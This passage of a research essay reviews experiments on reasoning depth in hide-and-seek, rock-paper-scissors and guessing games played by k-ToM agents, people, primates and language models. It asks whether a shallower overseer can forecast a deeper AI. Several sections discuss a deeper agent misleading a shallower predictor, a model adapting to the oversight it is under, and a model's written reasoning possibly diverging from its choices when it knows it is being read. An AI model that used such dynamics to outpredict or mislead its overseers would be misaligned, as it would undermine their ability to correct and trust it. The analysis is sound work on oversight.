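To test this, researchers need opponents that react to the player and whose depth they can set. Several groups have used k-ToM agents, where k is the number of layers of belief.

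### How a k-ToM agent learns

Most of these experiments use hide-and-seek with two hiding places, such as a wall and a tree. The seeker scores by looking in the right place, and otherwise the hider scores.

Suppose the program is the hider and expects the seeker to look behind the wall with probability p. Hiding behind the wall then succeeds with probability 1 − p and hiding behind the tree with probability p, a difference of 1 − 2p. The program hides behind the wall with probability

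s((1 − 2p) / β)

where s(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability, and β sets how often the program departs from its best option. All k-ToM agents choose this way. They differ in how they arrive at p.

A 0-ToM agent tracks how often the seeker looks in each place, without asking why. It keeps an estimate m of the seeker's tendency, where s(m) is roughly the probability of looking behind the wall, and a number u for its uncertainty about m. After each round it updates u and then m:

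new u = 1 / [1 / (old u + v) + s(old m) × (1 − s(old m))]

new m = old m + new u × (a − s(old m))

Here a is 1 if the seeker looked behind the wall and 0 if not, and v is the agent's assumption about how quickly tendencies drift. The term in the last brackets is the agent's surprise. The agent changes its estimate more when the move surprised it and when it was unsure beforehand.

For example, suppose m starts at 0 (a forecast of 50%), u is 0.8 and v is 0.2. If the seeker looks behind the wall, m rises to 0.4 and the forecast to about 60%. If the seeker looks there again, the forecast rises to about 67%, and the agent becomes more likely to hide behind the tree. The full program also accounts for uncertainty about m, which moves these forecasts slightly towards 50%. When v is 0, the agent ends up matching the seeker's overall frequencies, as in fictitious play.

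A 1-ToM agent assumes that the seeker is a 0-ToM agent. It runs its own past hiding places through the 0-ToM update to estimate where the seeker expects it to hide, and then works out where such a seeker would look. It doesn't know the seeker's values of v and β, so it has to learn them. If θ stands for its estimate of both, then

new θ = old θ + u × w × (a − p)

where p is its forecast, u is its uncertainty about θ, and w is how much the forecast would change if θ changed. (Since θ holds two numbers, u and w are arrays.) This has the same form as the 0-ToM update, but the agent is now learning how its opponent learns.

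Agents at 2-ToM and above also have to infer the opponent's level. A 2-ToM agent assigns a probability to each possible opponent, 0-ToM and 1-ToM. After each move, it multiplies each probability by how likely that type was to make the move, then rescales them to sum to 1. Suppose it starts at 50% each, and a 0-ToM seeker would look behind the wall 80% of the time and a 1-ToM seeker 30%. If the seeker looks behind the wall, the probability that it is 0-ToM rises to 73%.

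### Five hundred rounds of feedback don't help the shallower program

In *Theory of Mind*, Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014) had agents from 0-ToM to 4-ToM play every opponent in that range. They repeated each pairing 500 times and examined the results after 512 rounds.

In hide-and-seek, the deeper agent always did better. The 1-ToM agent predicted 0-ToM very well, while 0-ToM was almost always wrong about 1-ToM. Random guessing would have been right half of the time, so 0-ToM predicted worse after learning from feedback than if it had learned nothing. It could have fixed this by expecting the opposite of its forecasts, but none of the explanations available to it would have led it to do so. When two agents of the same level played each other, their forecasts were no better than chance.

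The deeper agent's advantage shrank as the gap in levels grew, which fits de Weerd's finding that extra layers add little to an agent's winnings. Devaine and colleagues attribute this to a deep agent having more to learn, since it must consider more types of opponent and so predicts each less accurately. Forecast accuracy followed nearly the same pattern as winnings, which suggests that opponents only slightly deeper than a shallow agent misled it most.

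The results were very different in a game that rewards both players for coordinating. Shallower agents predicted deeper ones accurately, and 1-ToM earned the most when its partner was more sophisticated. A deeper agent that is rewarded for coordinating gains nothing by misleading its partner. How well an overseer can predict another system may therefore depend as much on that system's goals as on the gap in depth.

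### Hide-and-seek or a slot machine?

People aren't restricted to a fixed list of explanations, so they might learn what 0-ToM couldn't. In *The Social Bayesian Brain*, Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014) tested 29 people and analysed data from 26, excluding three who did very badly on a memory task.

Each person played four games of hide-and-seek as the seeker and four sessions on a pair of slot machines, one of which paid out each time. The two tasks had the same underlying structure. In each, participants played 60 rounds against each of four opponents: a random sequence that favoured one option 65% of the time, a 0-ToM agent, a 1-ToM agent and a 2-ToM agent. They had 1.3 seconds to choose and then saw which option had been right. Because the laboratory doesn't allow researchers to lie to participants, the instructions said only that they would play hide-and-seek "against four different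 players". Participants played in a room full of other participants and were left to infer who those players were.

The score was the number of correct choices minus the number of wrong ones. Participants averaged +1.79 per game when they thought they were playing hide-and-seek and −1.28 when they thought they were using slot machines. In the hide-and-seek version, they beat every opponent except 2-ToM, against which they broke even. In the slot-machine version, they beat the random sequence, broke even with 0-ToM and lost to both 1-ToM and 2-ToM. In both versions, scores fell as the opponent became more sophisticated.

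The difference between the two versions is statistically clear but very small. A score of +1.79 means about 31 correct choices out of 60, and −1.28 means just over 29. Someone who always picked the favoured option against the random sequence would average +18 in that game. If they flipped a coin against the other three opponents, they would average +4.5 overall, more than twice what participants averaged in hide-and-seek. So thinking about a mind kept people from being exploited, but it didn't make them good at predicting these agents.

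On the slot machines, people tended to repeat their own last choice and to pick whichever option had just won. A program that tracks habits can exploit both tendencies. In hide-and-seek, people switched more often and copied the opponent less. Afterwards, most said they had tried to adapt to their opponent in hide-and-seek but had looked for patterns over time in the slot machines. They knew the slot machines followed some rule and saw the result of every choice, but they were looking for the wrong kind of rule.

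Even people who were losing showed hardly any sign of improvement within a session. This is the closest the experiment comes to testing whether feedback helps, and the result is discouraging. But the 60 rounds took only a few minutes, at little more than a second per choice, so the result is weak evidence about a predictor who has weeks to study an opponent's record.

Everyone played hide-and-seek first, so they may have done worse on the slot machines because they were tired. Devaine and colleagues doubt this, since people did equally well in both versions against the random sequence.

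### Autistic adults and other primates

A later experiment dealt with the problem of order by mixing the two versions together. Forgeot d'Arc, Devaine and Daunizeau (2020), in *Social behavioural adaptation in Autism*, had 24 autistic and 24 non-autistic adults play 16 games each. The non-autistic adults again did better when they thought they were playing against a person, but only against 1-ToM and 2-ToM. Tiredness is therefore unlikely to explain the first result.

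The autistic adults did equally well whatever they had been told. They lost to 1-ToM and 2-ToM in both versions but beat 0-ToM, while the non-autistic adults only broke even against it. The choices of most autistic participants fitted a method called influence learning. An influence learner tracks the opponent's moves, as 0-ToM does, but adjusts its forecast for the effect its own last move probably had on the opponent. It doesn't represent what the opponent believes. In simulations, influence learning beats 0-ToM and loses to deeper opponents, as these participants did.

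The top prize was $10 in half of the games and one cent in the rest, but this made no difference to either group's results. Higher stakes had slightly improved people's forecasts in the one-shot experiment on stakes. Lack of effort doesn't seem to have held people back here, although a choice that takes 1.3 seconds leaves little time for extra thought.

In *Reading wild minds*, Devaine, San-Galli and colleagues (2017) played the game with 39 animals from seven primate species, including lemurs, macaques, gorillas and chimpanzees. A familiar caregiver hid food in one hand, following a program's instructions, and the animal pointed to a hand. The animals did well against the biased random sequence, so they understood the task. They lost to both 0-ToM and 1-ToM, although the schedule gave each animal up to 240 rounds against each.

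Species with larger brains were more likely to play as if the caregiver had intentions, but they scored worse overall. The great apes' choices best fitted a version of influence learning that assumes the other player wants to cooperate. That assumption is reasonable for someone who brings food every day, but it was wrong in this game. Attributing intentions to an opponent helps only if the predictor is roughly right about what the opponent wants.

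| Players | Against 0-ToM | Against 1-ToM | Against 2-ToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, hide-and-seek | won | won | broke even |
| Students, slot machines | broke even | lost | lost |
| Non-autistic adults, hide-and-seek | broke even | did not lose | did not lose |
| Non-autistic adults, slot machines | broke even | lost | lost |
| Autistic adults, either version | won | lost | lost |
| Other primates | lost | lost | – |

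The people in the first four rows got the same kind of feedback in both versions, but they did better when they knew that something with a goal was reacting to them. An overseer who looks for statistical regularities in a model that is adapting to the oversight would be in the same position as the slot-machine players.

### Rock-paper-scissors against opponents at levels 0 to 2

The most recent evidence is more encouraging about how far people can reason. In *A neural signature of adaptive mentalization*, Buergi, Aydogan and colleagues (2026) studied 553 people playing repeated rock-paper-scissors and similar games in nine substudies. The researchers varied the number of moves, the payoffs, whether players could see the history of the game, and whether the opponent was a person or a program.

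To estimate how people reasoned, they built a model called CHASE (short for Cognitive Hierarchy Assessment). In this model, a level-0 player tends to repeat its own recent moves. Each move has a strength A, which changes after every round:

new A = old A + α × (1 if the player chose that move, otherwise 0, minus old A)

A larger α gives recent rounds more weight. Players at higher levels respond to these habits. Suppose Ann and Bob have both mostly played rock. If Bob is at level 0, he will probably play rock again. At level 1, he expects Ann to play rock, so he plays paper. At level 2, he expects Ann to play paper in response to his own habit, so he plays scissors.

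Ann can therefore learn about Bob's level from his moves. If he plays scissors, she raises the probability that he is at level 2 and lowers the others. She then predicts his next move by averaging over the levels she considers possible, weighted by probability. In the model, each person has a maximum level and considers only opponents below it. Another parameter sets how strongly they react to evidence about the opponent's level. CHASE explained people's choices better than the alternatives Buergi and colleagues tested, which included simple reinforcement of winning moves.

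In two of the substudies, 86 people played against programs at levels 0, 1 and 2 for 40 rounds at a time. They thought they were playing other people. In a separate check, participants rated programs and people as equally human.

Participants won more often than they lost against opponents at all three levels. Their score (wins minus losses, divided by total rounds) fell by about 0.06 with each extra level, or two to three fewer net wins over 40 rounds. About 78% of participants correctly inferred their opponents' levels, and the model estimated a maximum level of 3 for 79% of participants. Participants also changed their beliefs about the opponent less as each game went on, as we would expect if they were settling on an answer.

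In one-shot guessing games, most people reason only one or two steps. Repeated play may lead them to reason further because they can observe what level 0 does instead of guessing. They also get many chances to test each theory about their opponent.

However, Buergi and colleagues kept each program at one level throughout a game and tuned its random deviations so that it seemed human but its strategy remained detectable. A real opponent could change its level once someone had worked it out.

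### Few of these people faced a deeper opponent

The 79% of people whose maximum level was 3 reasoned further than every opponent they played. Their success shows that people can learn to predict shallower opponents, but an overseer has to predict a deeper one. The experiment also can't show whether these people could go beyond level 3, because level 3 is the best response to the deepest opponent they faced.

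The deepest agent in the hide-and-seek experiments, 2-ToM, reasons more deeply than a level-2 player in CHASE because the two scales start at different points. 0-ToM already responds to a forecast of the other player's moves, so it corresponds to level 1 in CHASE.

| What the player can do | Level in CHASE | k-ToM agent |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat its own habits | 0 | – |
| Respond to the opponent's habits | 1 | 0-ToM |
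| Respond to an opponent who is responding to its habits | 2 | 1-ToM |
| Respond to an opponent who does that too | 3 | 2-ToM |

With the numbering aligned, the two sets of results agree quite well. Devaine and colleagues report that in the original hide-and-seek experiment, 59% of people played most like 2-ToM and 26% like 1-ToM, so both sets of results put most people at about level 3. People beat opponents at levels 0 to 2 and broke even against opponents at level 3, their own level. The match is only approximate because the games differ and the k-ToM agents learn during play, while the rock-paper-scissors programs kept to one level. Still, we would expect this pattern if people can learn to predict opponents up to one level below their own limit and no higher.

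To test that limit, we need people who faced an opponent at or above it. In rock-paper-scissors, these were the fifth of participants whose estimated maximum was below 3. In hide-and-seek, they were the quarter who played like 1-ToM and sometimes faced 2-ToM. Both articles report average scores across all participants, so these people's results are mixed with those of deeper players.

Separating them would not settle the question, because the estimates come from the same games as the scores. If someone never works out how to beat a level-2 opponent, the model gives that person a maximum below 3. If people with low maximums did badly against level-2 opponents, that would partly reflect how researchers had classified them. A fair test would measure each person's limit in one game, then have them play a different game against opponents one, two and three levels above that limit.

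The limit could also be difficult to measure separately. In *Belief over Reward in Human and AI Competition*, Griessinger, Coricelli and Khamassi found no direct link between how people learned in a repeated game and how far they reasoned in one-shot games.

Depth also wasn't the only thing that decided who won in their repeated game. One player's largest payoff came from the option that the equilibrium strategy uses most often, while the other's came from the option it uses least, so the second player had to resist the temptation to overuse it. When people played each other, only 15% of those in the second role outscored their opponents. More sophisticated learners in that role lost by less, and their opponents earned less (a correlation of −0.58), but their own total earnings weren't significantly higher.

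Griessinger and colleagues also had people play against two programs, a fictitious player and an influence learner. Influence learning best described most of the human players too. The influence learner, the more sophisticated program, was therefore about as deep as most of the people and deeper than only about a third of them.

The clearest cases of a shallow predictor facing a deeper opponent are therefore the slot-machine players, the autistic adults and the other primates. Each group lost to 1-ToM on average. The slot-machine players' problem was their approach rather than their ability, since the same people did not lose at hide-and-seek.

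### Learning the pattern without the reasoning

A predictor doesn't have to reproduce an opponent's reasoning if the opponent's moves follow a pattern. When k-ToM agents played hide-and-seek against a random opponent, Devaine and colleagues fitted a weighted sum of both players' recent moves to the agents' choices. This formula doesn't model beliefs at all, but it matched 86% of the choices at the lowest level and 72% at the highest they tried, 3-ToM.

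People seem able to find only some kinds of patterns in an opponent's play. In *Repeated rock, paper, scissors play reveals limits in adaptive sequential behavior* (2024), participants played against programs that followed fixed patterns. They noticed and exploited patterns in how an opponent moved from one choice to the next but had great difficulty with more complicated ones. In a second experiment, programs exploited patterns in the participants' own play, and participants could correct only similarly simple ones.

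Choices based on simple patterns can also look like reasoning about minds. *Estimating the Use of Higher-Order Theory of Mind Using Computational Agents* fitted several strategies to the choices of children and adults in matching pennies, a game with the same structure as hide-and-seek. Many players seemed to reason about their opponent's beliefs, but the method also often classified players as only reacting to the previous round. This is a reason to be cautious about any estimate of how many people reason at level 3.

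Someone who can't find a pattern can still avoid being exploited. Sundvall and Dyson (2022), in *Breaking the bonds of reinforcement*, had people play rock-paper-scissors against exploitable and unexploitable programs. People learned to beat the exploitable ones and played almost at random against the others. Random play breaks even on average against any opponent, however deep, so the slot-machine players would have done better against 1-ToM and 2-ToM by flipping a coin.

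A computer could fit the weighted formula for an overseer who can't see the pattern. But the 72% comes from games in which the seeker moved at random rather than acting on the forecasts. Once a seeker acts on the formula, its own moves follow a pattern, and a k-ToM hider will begin to learn that pattern and change where it hides.

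## What do people expect of an AI opponent, and how deeply do language models reason?

Participants in the hide-and-seek and rock-paper-scissors experiments usually believed they were facing people or slot machines. An overseer knows that the other party is an AI system, and may have firm ideas about how such systems behave before seeing this one act. If those ideas are wrong, the overseer's first forecasts will be wrong too.

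In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), Barak and Costa-Gomes had the same students play the two-thirds game against people and against large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

### The same students against people and against chatbots

In April 2024, 72 students who were not studying economics played in groups of three for a prize of £3. They first played several versions of the game against each other, without learning any results. They then played against ChatGPT and Claude, which the instructions described as advanced chatbots. The researchers had already asked each chatbot for a number and used those numbers to decide who won.

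| | Against people | Against chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Average pick | 29 | 23 |
| Share picking 0 | 4.2% | 15.3% |
| Average pick, leaving out zeros | 30.5 | 27.2 |

Half of the students picked a lower number against the chatbots, by an average of 18 points, and 38% picked a higher one, by an average of 7 points. Some of these changes are probably noise, but the students clearly had different expectations of how a chatbot plays.

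Most of the difference in the averages comes from students who picked 0. Eleven did so against the chatbots, compared with three against people.

Practice may explain part of the change, because every student faced the chatbots after facing people. In one session, the two-thirds game against people was the first task. Without that session's 18 students, the difference in averages shrinks from 6 points to 4.1, and a difference of that size could be due to chance. The remaining students still chose zero three times as often against the chatbots, though that difference is also of borderline statistical significance.

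Students who were good at the game were more likely to pick 0 against the chatbots. Barak and Costa-Gomes classed students as having high reasoning ability mainly by whether they found the best choice in a two-player version. The article gives the size of this group as 12 in one place and 17 in another, but on either count about a third of the group picked 0 against the chatbots, compared with roughly a tenth of the other students.

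Six of the eleven students who picked 0 explained that the chatbots could reason their way to 0 or would know the game already. Four others expected the chatbots to cooperate, so that everyone would pick 0 and split the prize. (Any number splits the prize if everyone picks it, so a wish to cooperate doesn't by itself lead to 0.)

These students had a definite forecast of a sophisticated opponent, whichever reason they gave. Other people also seem to find sophisticated opponents easy to predict. *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 72% of participants felt they could predict a game theorist better than a granny.

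### The chatbots picked 50

Both chatbots, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, picked 50, the level-0 number. A student who expected them to pick 0 was wrong by 50 points. The students would have forecast better if they had assumed the chatbots were less sophisticated than people. Someone facing two opponents who pick 50 hits the target exactly by picking 28.6, which is almost the students' average pick against each other.

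The students who picked 0 won despite this mistake, because any number below 50 beats two opponents who pick 50. They would not have learned from winning that their forecast was wrong.

But within 18 months, many models did play as those students had expected. In *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, Kim (2025) tested 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in October 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model played the two-thirds game 50 times against each of three kinds of opponent: people, AI models, and AI models "like you". The table gives median picks.

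| Model | Against people | Against AI models | Against AI models "like you" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Median of the 21 models that told opponents apart | 20 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-3.5 still picked 50 regardless of opponent, so the answer the students faced was typical of that model. Of the 21 models that distinguished between opponents, 12 had a median of 0 against AI models. The other nine also picked lower numbers against AI models than against people, but their medians were above 0.

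A student who picked 0 against GPT-5 might have been right, but only if GPT-5's prompt had described its opponents as AI models. In the 2024 experiment, the prompt described the other players as "anonymous", and one of them was a person. The newer models typically changed their pick by 20 points when a few words about the opponent changed. An overseer forecasting such a model's choice needs to know how the prompt describes the other players as well as how capable the model is. As of December 2026, all 28 models are more than a year old and well behind the strongest available.

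Kim interprets the lower picks against AI models as evidence of self-awareness. But a model could also pick lower because computers are commonly associated with logic, even if it had no concept of itself. The words "like you" made little difference. For 13 of the 21 models, the median was the same with and without them.

A pick of 20 is slightly too low against people, because it is the best response to an average of about 30 and Nagel's players averaged 36.73. Alekseenko and colleagues tested five models from 2024 or 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two versions of GPT-4o) on 16 versions of the game. They found that the models similarly treated their opponents as more sophisticated than human players do.

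### A low number can come from shallow reasoning

In the two-player version of the game, two thirds of the average is always closer to the lower pick. If the players pick 30 and 20, for example, the target is 16.7 and the 20 wins. Picking 0 therefore never loses, so anyone who notices this doesn't need to think about the opponent.

In *Approximating Human Strategic Reasoning with LLM-Enhanced Recursive Reasoners Leveraging Multi-agent Hypergames*, Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025) had four models from 2024 play this version. They reworded the instructions so that the models were less likely to recognise the game, and compared the results with those of 132 students and 130 professionals from an earlier experiment. They also had each model count the steps of reasoning about others in its own written explanation.

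| Player | Average pick | Level implied by the average | Steps in the written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 35.6 | 0.84 | – |
| Professionals | 27.7 | 1.45 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 29.7 | 1.28 | 2.17 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.9 | 1.92 | 2.17 |
| GPT-4o mini | 15.3 | 2.92 | 2.57 |
| GPT-4o | 11.2 | 3.69 | 2.27 |

(For the same experiment, Alekseenko and colleagues give the professionals' average as 22.)

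GPT-4o's average pick implied about two more levels of reasoning than the professionals' did. But 36% of the professionals and 10% of the students picked 0, the best choice, and none of the models ever did. The five models that Alekseenko and colleagues tested also missed it. GPT-4o's picks also implied more steps than its explanations contained, so the two measures of depth give different results even for a single model.

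Role-playing moved the models in the right direction, but not far enough. When Trencsenyi and colleagues had GPT-4o act as a first-year student and then as a professor of game theory, its average fell by 3.5 points, from 14 to 10.5, while the real students and professionals were about 8 points apart.

These models are at least two years old, and it would be surprising if the strongest current models still missed such a simple solution. The measurement problem remains, because a researcher who converts a model's number into a level assumes that the model chose that number by level-k reasoning.

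The model may instead have seen the answer. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, argues that language models reach textbook solutions by recalling and recombining their training text, which is full of worked examples of these games. People have to calculate with limited attention and memory, so they stop early. If Teo is right, a pick of 0 is evidence that a model knows the game, but not of how far it can reason about an opponent. That would make the model easier to oversee in familiar games, because a much weaker overseer could look up the same solution, but the overseer would have nothing to look up in unfamiliar games.

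### Do larger models reason further?

A second study, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026), tested six sizes of one model family, Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Even the largest is small and old by current standards, but comparing models from one family removes many differences other than size.

In the two-thirds game, larger models mostly picked lower numbers, except for the models with 3 billion and 32 billion parameters. Teo repeated the test at five settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. At three of those settings, the numbers picked by the other four models fell with each increase in size. Four models would fall into that order by chance one time in 24, so this is only modest evidence that larger models reason more deeply.

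The 32-billion model picked 44.4 almost every time. That is less than one step of reasoning from a level-0 average of 50. But 44.4 is also the highest number left after two rounds of deleting senseless choices, so the model may have taken two steps by a method that the level-k scale doesn't measure.

The 3-billion-parameter model's result depended on how much Teo compressed it to save memory. With four bits per parameter, it averaged about 0.9, close to the Nash equilibrium. With eight bits it averaged 44.5 and with sixteen 39.2, which both indicate reasoning below level 1. An overseer who used the four-bit version's level to predict either of the others would have been badly wrong.

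### Do models adjust as a game goes on?

Teo concludes that the models are static, meaning that training attaches a level to each type of game and a model stays at that level as play continues. The evidence comes from a public goods game, because each simulated player in the two-thirds game made only one pick. In the public goods game, four players each receive 20 tokens per round for ten rounds and decide how many to put in a shared pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to every player, so the group gains but the contributor loses 0.6.

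People's contributions in this game fell by 0.91 tokens a round. The models' contributions rose by an average of 0.13 to 0.24 tokens a round, depending on model size. Pointing out which round was the last made almost no difference to the 32-billion-parameter model, although a selfish player would contribute nothing in that round.

These results don't show that the models ignored what the other players did. When Teo gave the 32-billion-parameter model a figure for the others' average contribution, it contributed about half a token more for each extra token in that average, similar to what people do. In the ten-round game, each model played with copies of itself. If the copies keep contributing, even a player that updates its beliefs after every round has little reason to cut back. Teo also notes that more capable models did stop cooperating in the final round of a benchmark.

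Two other studies found that models do change their play over repeated rounds. In *Game-theory behaviour of large language models*, simulated players in a guessing game started at levels 0 to 1, below most people, but moved towards the equilibrium much as people do.

*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) provides stronger evidence because it tested leading models from early 2026 against opponents that were not copies of themselves. Each model played 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against 15 programs of varying complexity, and 411 people had played against such programs in an earlier experiment. The models won more often than the people did, and against more complex programs. A player can exploit an unknown pattern only by learning from earlier rounds, so these models are not "static". An overseer who expected such a model to keep playing as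 it did in the early rounds would make worse predictions as the model adapted.

### Telling a model how far its opponent reasons

Researchers first tried to deepen models' reasoning with an external procedure. In *K-Level Reasoning*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2024) wrote one that makes GPT-4 reason in levels. Before GPT-4 chooses, the procedure opens a separate session for each opponent, where GPT-4 predicts what that opponent will do. It then passes the predictions to the session that makes the choice. To add a level, each opponent's session first uses the same method to predict what everyone else will do.

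The test was a ten-round game in which players guess 0.8 of the average. GPT-4's first picks implied a depth of 0.25 with a plain prompt and 1.89 with the deepest version of the procedure. Its forecasts of its opponents were also closer to the truth from the first round than when Zhang and colleagues simply told it to predict its opponents before choosing, and they became very accurate in the second half of the game.

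Reasoning one level further than the opponent worked best. Against opponents with a plain prompt, GPT-4 won 82% of rounds with the two-level procedure and 77% with the three-level one. Against opponents using the two-level procedure themselves, the extra level raised its win rate from 52% to 60%. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and later models can reason through these levels without a procedure.

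Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, tested how long those chains can get in four models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Qwen 3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B. These are much closer to current models than the others in this section, though stronger models were available by December 2026.

Researchers designed games that give each level a different choice. In the newest, five players sit in a ring and each picks a number from 1 to 20. A player earns a bonus of 10 for picking exactly 3 less than the neighbour on one side, and a bonus of 3 for picking exactly 7 more than the neighbour on the other. If level 0 picks 20, levels 1 to 9 pick 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13. A model that keeps subtracting 3 would pick 8 at level 4 instead of 18.

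In one condition, the prompt described how far the opponent reasons, from level 0 to level 9, and the model had to play one level higher. In the other, the model saw 30 of the opponent's past moves, with some random variation, and had to infer the level. The table shows how often each model's choice was exactly right.

| Game | Claude Sonnet 4.6, told the level | Other three models, told the level | All four models, inferring the level |
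|---|---|---|---|
| Modified version of the ten-box game | 49% | 88.5–91% | 80.5–90.5% |
| Five-player ring | 41% | 71–87% | 55–66% |
| Auction in which losers also pay | 54% | 87.5–92.5% | 10–18% |
| Game of demanding shares of a fixed sum | 49% | 83.5–88% | 0.5–2.5% |

When told the opponent's level, three of the models usually worked through up to ten steps correctly, far more than the one or two that people typically manage. The ring game was new, so the models can't have recalled its solution. This counts against the view that they only retrieve textbook answers, although the prompt told them how many steps to take.

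Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to stop one level short when the right answer was above level 4, although each best response it worked out was correct. At about the same point, the prompts switched from describing the opponent's thinking in words to giving its level as a number, so Sonnet may have matched that number instead of going one higher. In that case, the errors would come from misreading the task rather than from a limit on how far it can reason.

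Inferring the opponent's level from past moves was much harder in some games. The scoring may explain part of the drop in accuracy, because it counted only the best response to the opponent's intended move as right. A model that responded sensibly to the whole spread of past moves could still be marked wrong. In the auction, at least 77.5% of each model's choices were within one level of the right answer.

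### Does the written reasoning match the choice?

These models write out their reasoning before they choose. Zhang and Sarkar had another model, Claude Opus 4.8, read that text without seeing the final choice and record which move the first model predicted its opponent would make. This let them compare the depth of the written reasoning with the depth of the choice.

When the prompt gave the opponent's level, the two depths were almost identical from level 1 to level 10. This is encouraging for a shallower overseer. Suppose the text shows that a model in the ring game expects its neighbours to pick 12. The overseer can predict the model's next move, 19, by working out one best response to that expectation, without following the six steps behind it.

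The models' choices matched their written expectations less reliably when they had to infer the opponent's level. Against level-9 opponents in the modified ten-box game, the models identified the opponent almost perfectly and should have picked 50, the lowest number allowed. In 64 of 80 trials they instead picked 70, the level-0 number, so a forecast based on their written expectations would have been wrong by 20 points. Against level-0 opponents, the models also described the opponent correctly but then played several levels too deep.

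Zhang and Sarkar tested only whether the text and the choice agree, not whether the text caused the choice. Their models also had no incentive to hide anything, since the opponent couldn't read the text. So their result doesn't show how well a model's written reasoning would predict its choices if the model had been told that an overseer was reading that reasoning.

### Is depth the right way to compare people and models?

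All of these studies place players on a single scale of reasoning depth, but two players who reason equally far can still interpret a signal differently. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) measures such differences in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Players give hints about the colour or number of each other's cards, and the team loses a life when someone plays a wrong card.

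The researchers used the hints and the visible cards to calculate the probability that each play would fail if hints had only their literal meaning. They subtracted the actual failure rate and called the difference the convention gap. A player who takes "this card is red" to mean "play this card now" fails less often than the literal calculation predicts, and so has a larger gap.

One study compared logs of human Hanabi games with agents from a five-level hierarchy. The agents are neural networks trained to play the game, not language models. Level 1 learned to take hints literally, and each higher level learned to interpret past moves as if the level below had made them. The gap rose from 1.6 percentage points at level 1 to 21.7 at level 5, and was 26.2 for people.

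The breakdown by situation doesn't support reading that figure as evidence that people reason further than level 5. In the situations where people and agents shared a convention, people were no closer to level 5 than to level 2. Much of the rest of the difference came from hints about one card that are meant to get the partner to play another. When people played a card that no hint had covered, straight after a colour hint about a different card, they failed 5.7% of the time, while the literal calculation gave a 69.6% chance of failure. Agents at every level learned to use such hints far less than people did.

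Fukushima and Puphal then tried to reproduce human play as a mixture of the five levels, as a cognitive hierarchy model would. The estimated average level reached the highest value they allowed, and the fit was still poor. Adding a fixed bonus in the situations where people beat every level fit much better. An observer who knew only the agents' conventions, even for all five levels, would keep mispredicting human play in those situations.

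The human players had learned their conventions from a community that writes them down and teaches them, so they didn't have to work them out during play. They also scored lower overall, averaging 18.5 points out of 25, compared with 24.2 for level 5. The levels differ somewhat from those in level-k models, because the agents did their reasoning during training and play without looking ahead.

Fukushima and Puphal trained a network to imitate people's moves in 1,700 games, but it learned only some of their conventions. It learned to play a card straight after a colour hint about that card. It did not learn the indirect hints, which are rare in the data, and its plays after them failed about as often as the literal calculation predicted. When the researchers trained networks to imitate level 5, the networks copied it more accurately as the number of games rose from 1,858 to 20,000, so a network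 trained on more human games might learn the rarer conventions too.

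## Can a weaker observer forecast what a capable AI model will do?

When told how far an opponent reasoned, Zhang and Sarkar's models almost always acted on what they had written. A capable model may therefore be easier to forecast than the argument about superhuman chess players suggests, if the observer has the right information about the model.

Other researchers have tried to forecast what models do outside games, such as whether they recommend a medical test or lie under pressure. Where these experiments measure a sophistication gap, they use benchmark scores, model size or release date instead of counting steps of reasoning.

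### Capable models are more consistent

Even a simple model is hard to forecast if it answers haphazardly. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether each of nine models answered questions about a case consistently enough for an observer to predict some of its answers from the others.

They used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model read a patient's profile and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, and judged whether a particular player was one. In the third, it read about a social science experiment and judged which of two groups would have the higher average result.

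The model answered 16 questions about each case. Three asked how likely the event was, one as a number, one on a verbal scale and one as a choice between ranges. The other 13 asked for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to screen the patient. Twelve of these expressed four trade-offs in three different ways. For example, in one version of a trade-off, the model was instructed to screen if the probability of disease was at least 20%. In another, missing a case was four times as bad as an unnecessary test. In the third, the model was offered a bet that wins four points if the patient is ill and loses one otherwise. In all three, the model should answer yes if the probability of disease is at least 20%.

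Smolin and Wilder assume that a single hidden number, z, lies behind all 16 answers. They interpret it as the model's degree of belief, from 0 to 1, that the event is true. The probability that the model says yes to a given decision is

s(α + β × ln(z / (1 − z)))

where s is the function from the hide-and-seek formulas that turns any number into a probability. Each decision has its own α and β, which the researchers estimate from the model's answers about other cases. Suppose α is 2.77 and β is 2 for the 20% rule. A model with a belief of 20% then says yes half of the time. At a belief of 30% it says yes 75% of the time, and at 10% it does so 16% of the time. A larger β would bring the model closer to a strict cut-off.

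The researchers forecast the decisions about a new patient from the model's three answers about likelihood. They infer which values of z would explain those answers, and the formula then gives a probability for each of the 13 decisions. They also ran the test in reverse, predicting the likelihood answers from the decisions.

Forecasts of what the most capable models would do had a concordance of 0.8 to 0.95. Concordance is the share of pairs of cases that a forecast ranks correctly, so guessing scores 0.5. Forecasts for less capable models scored much lower, and models that ranked higher on a general index of capability were generally more predictable.

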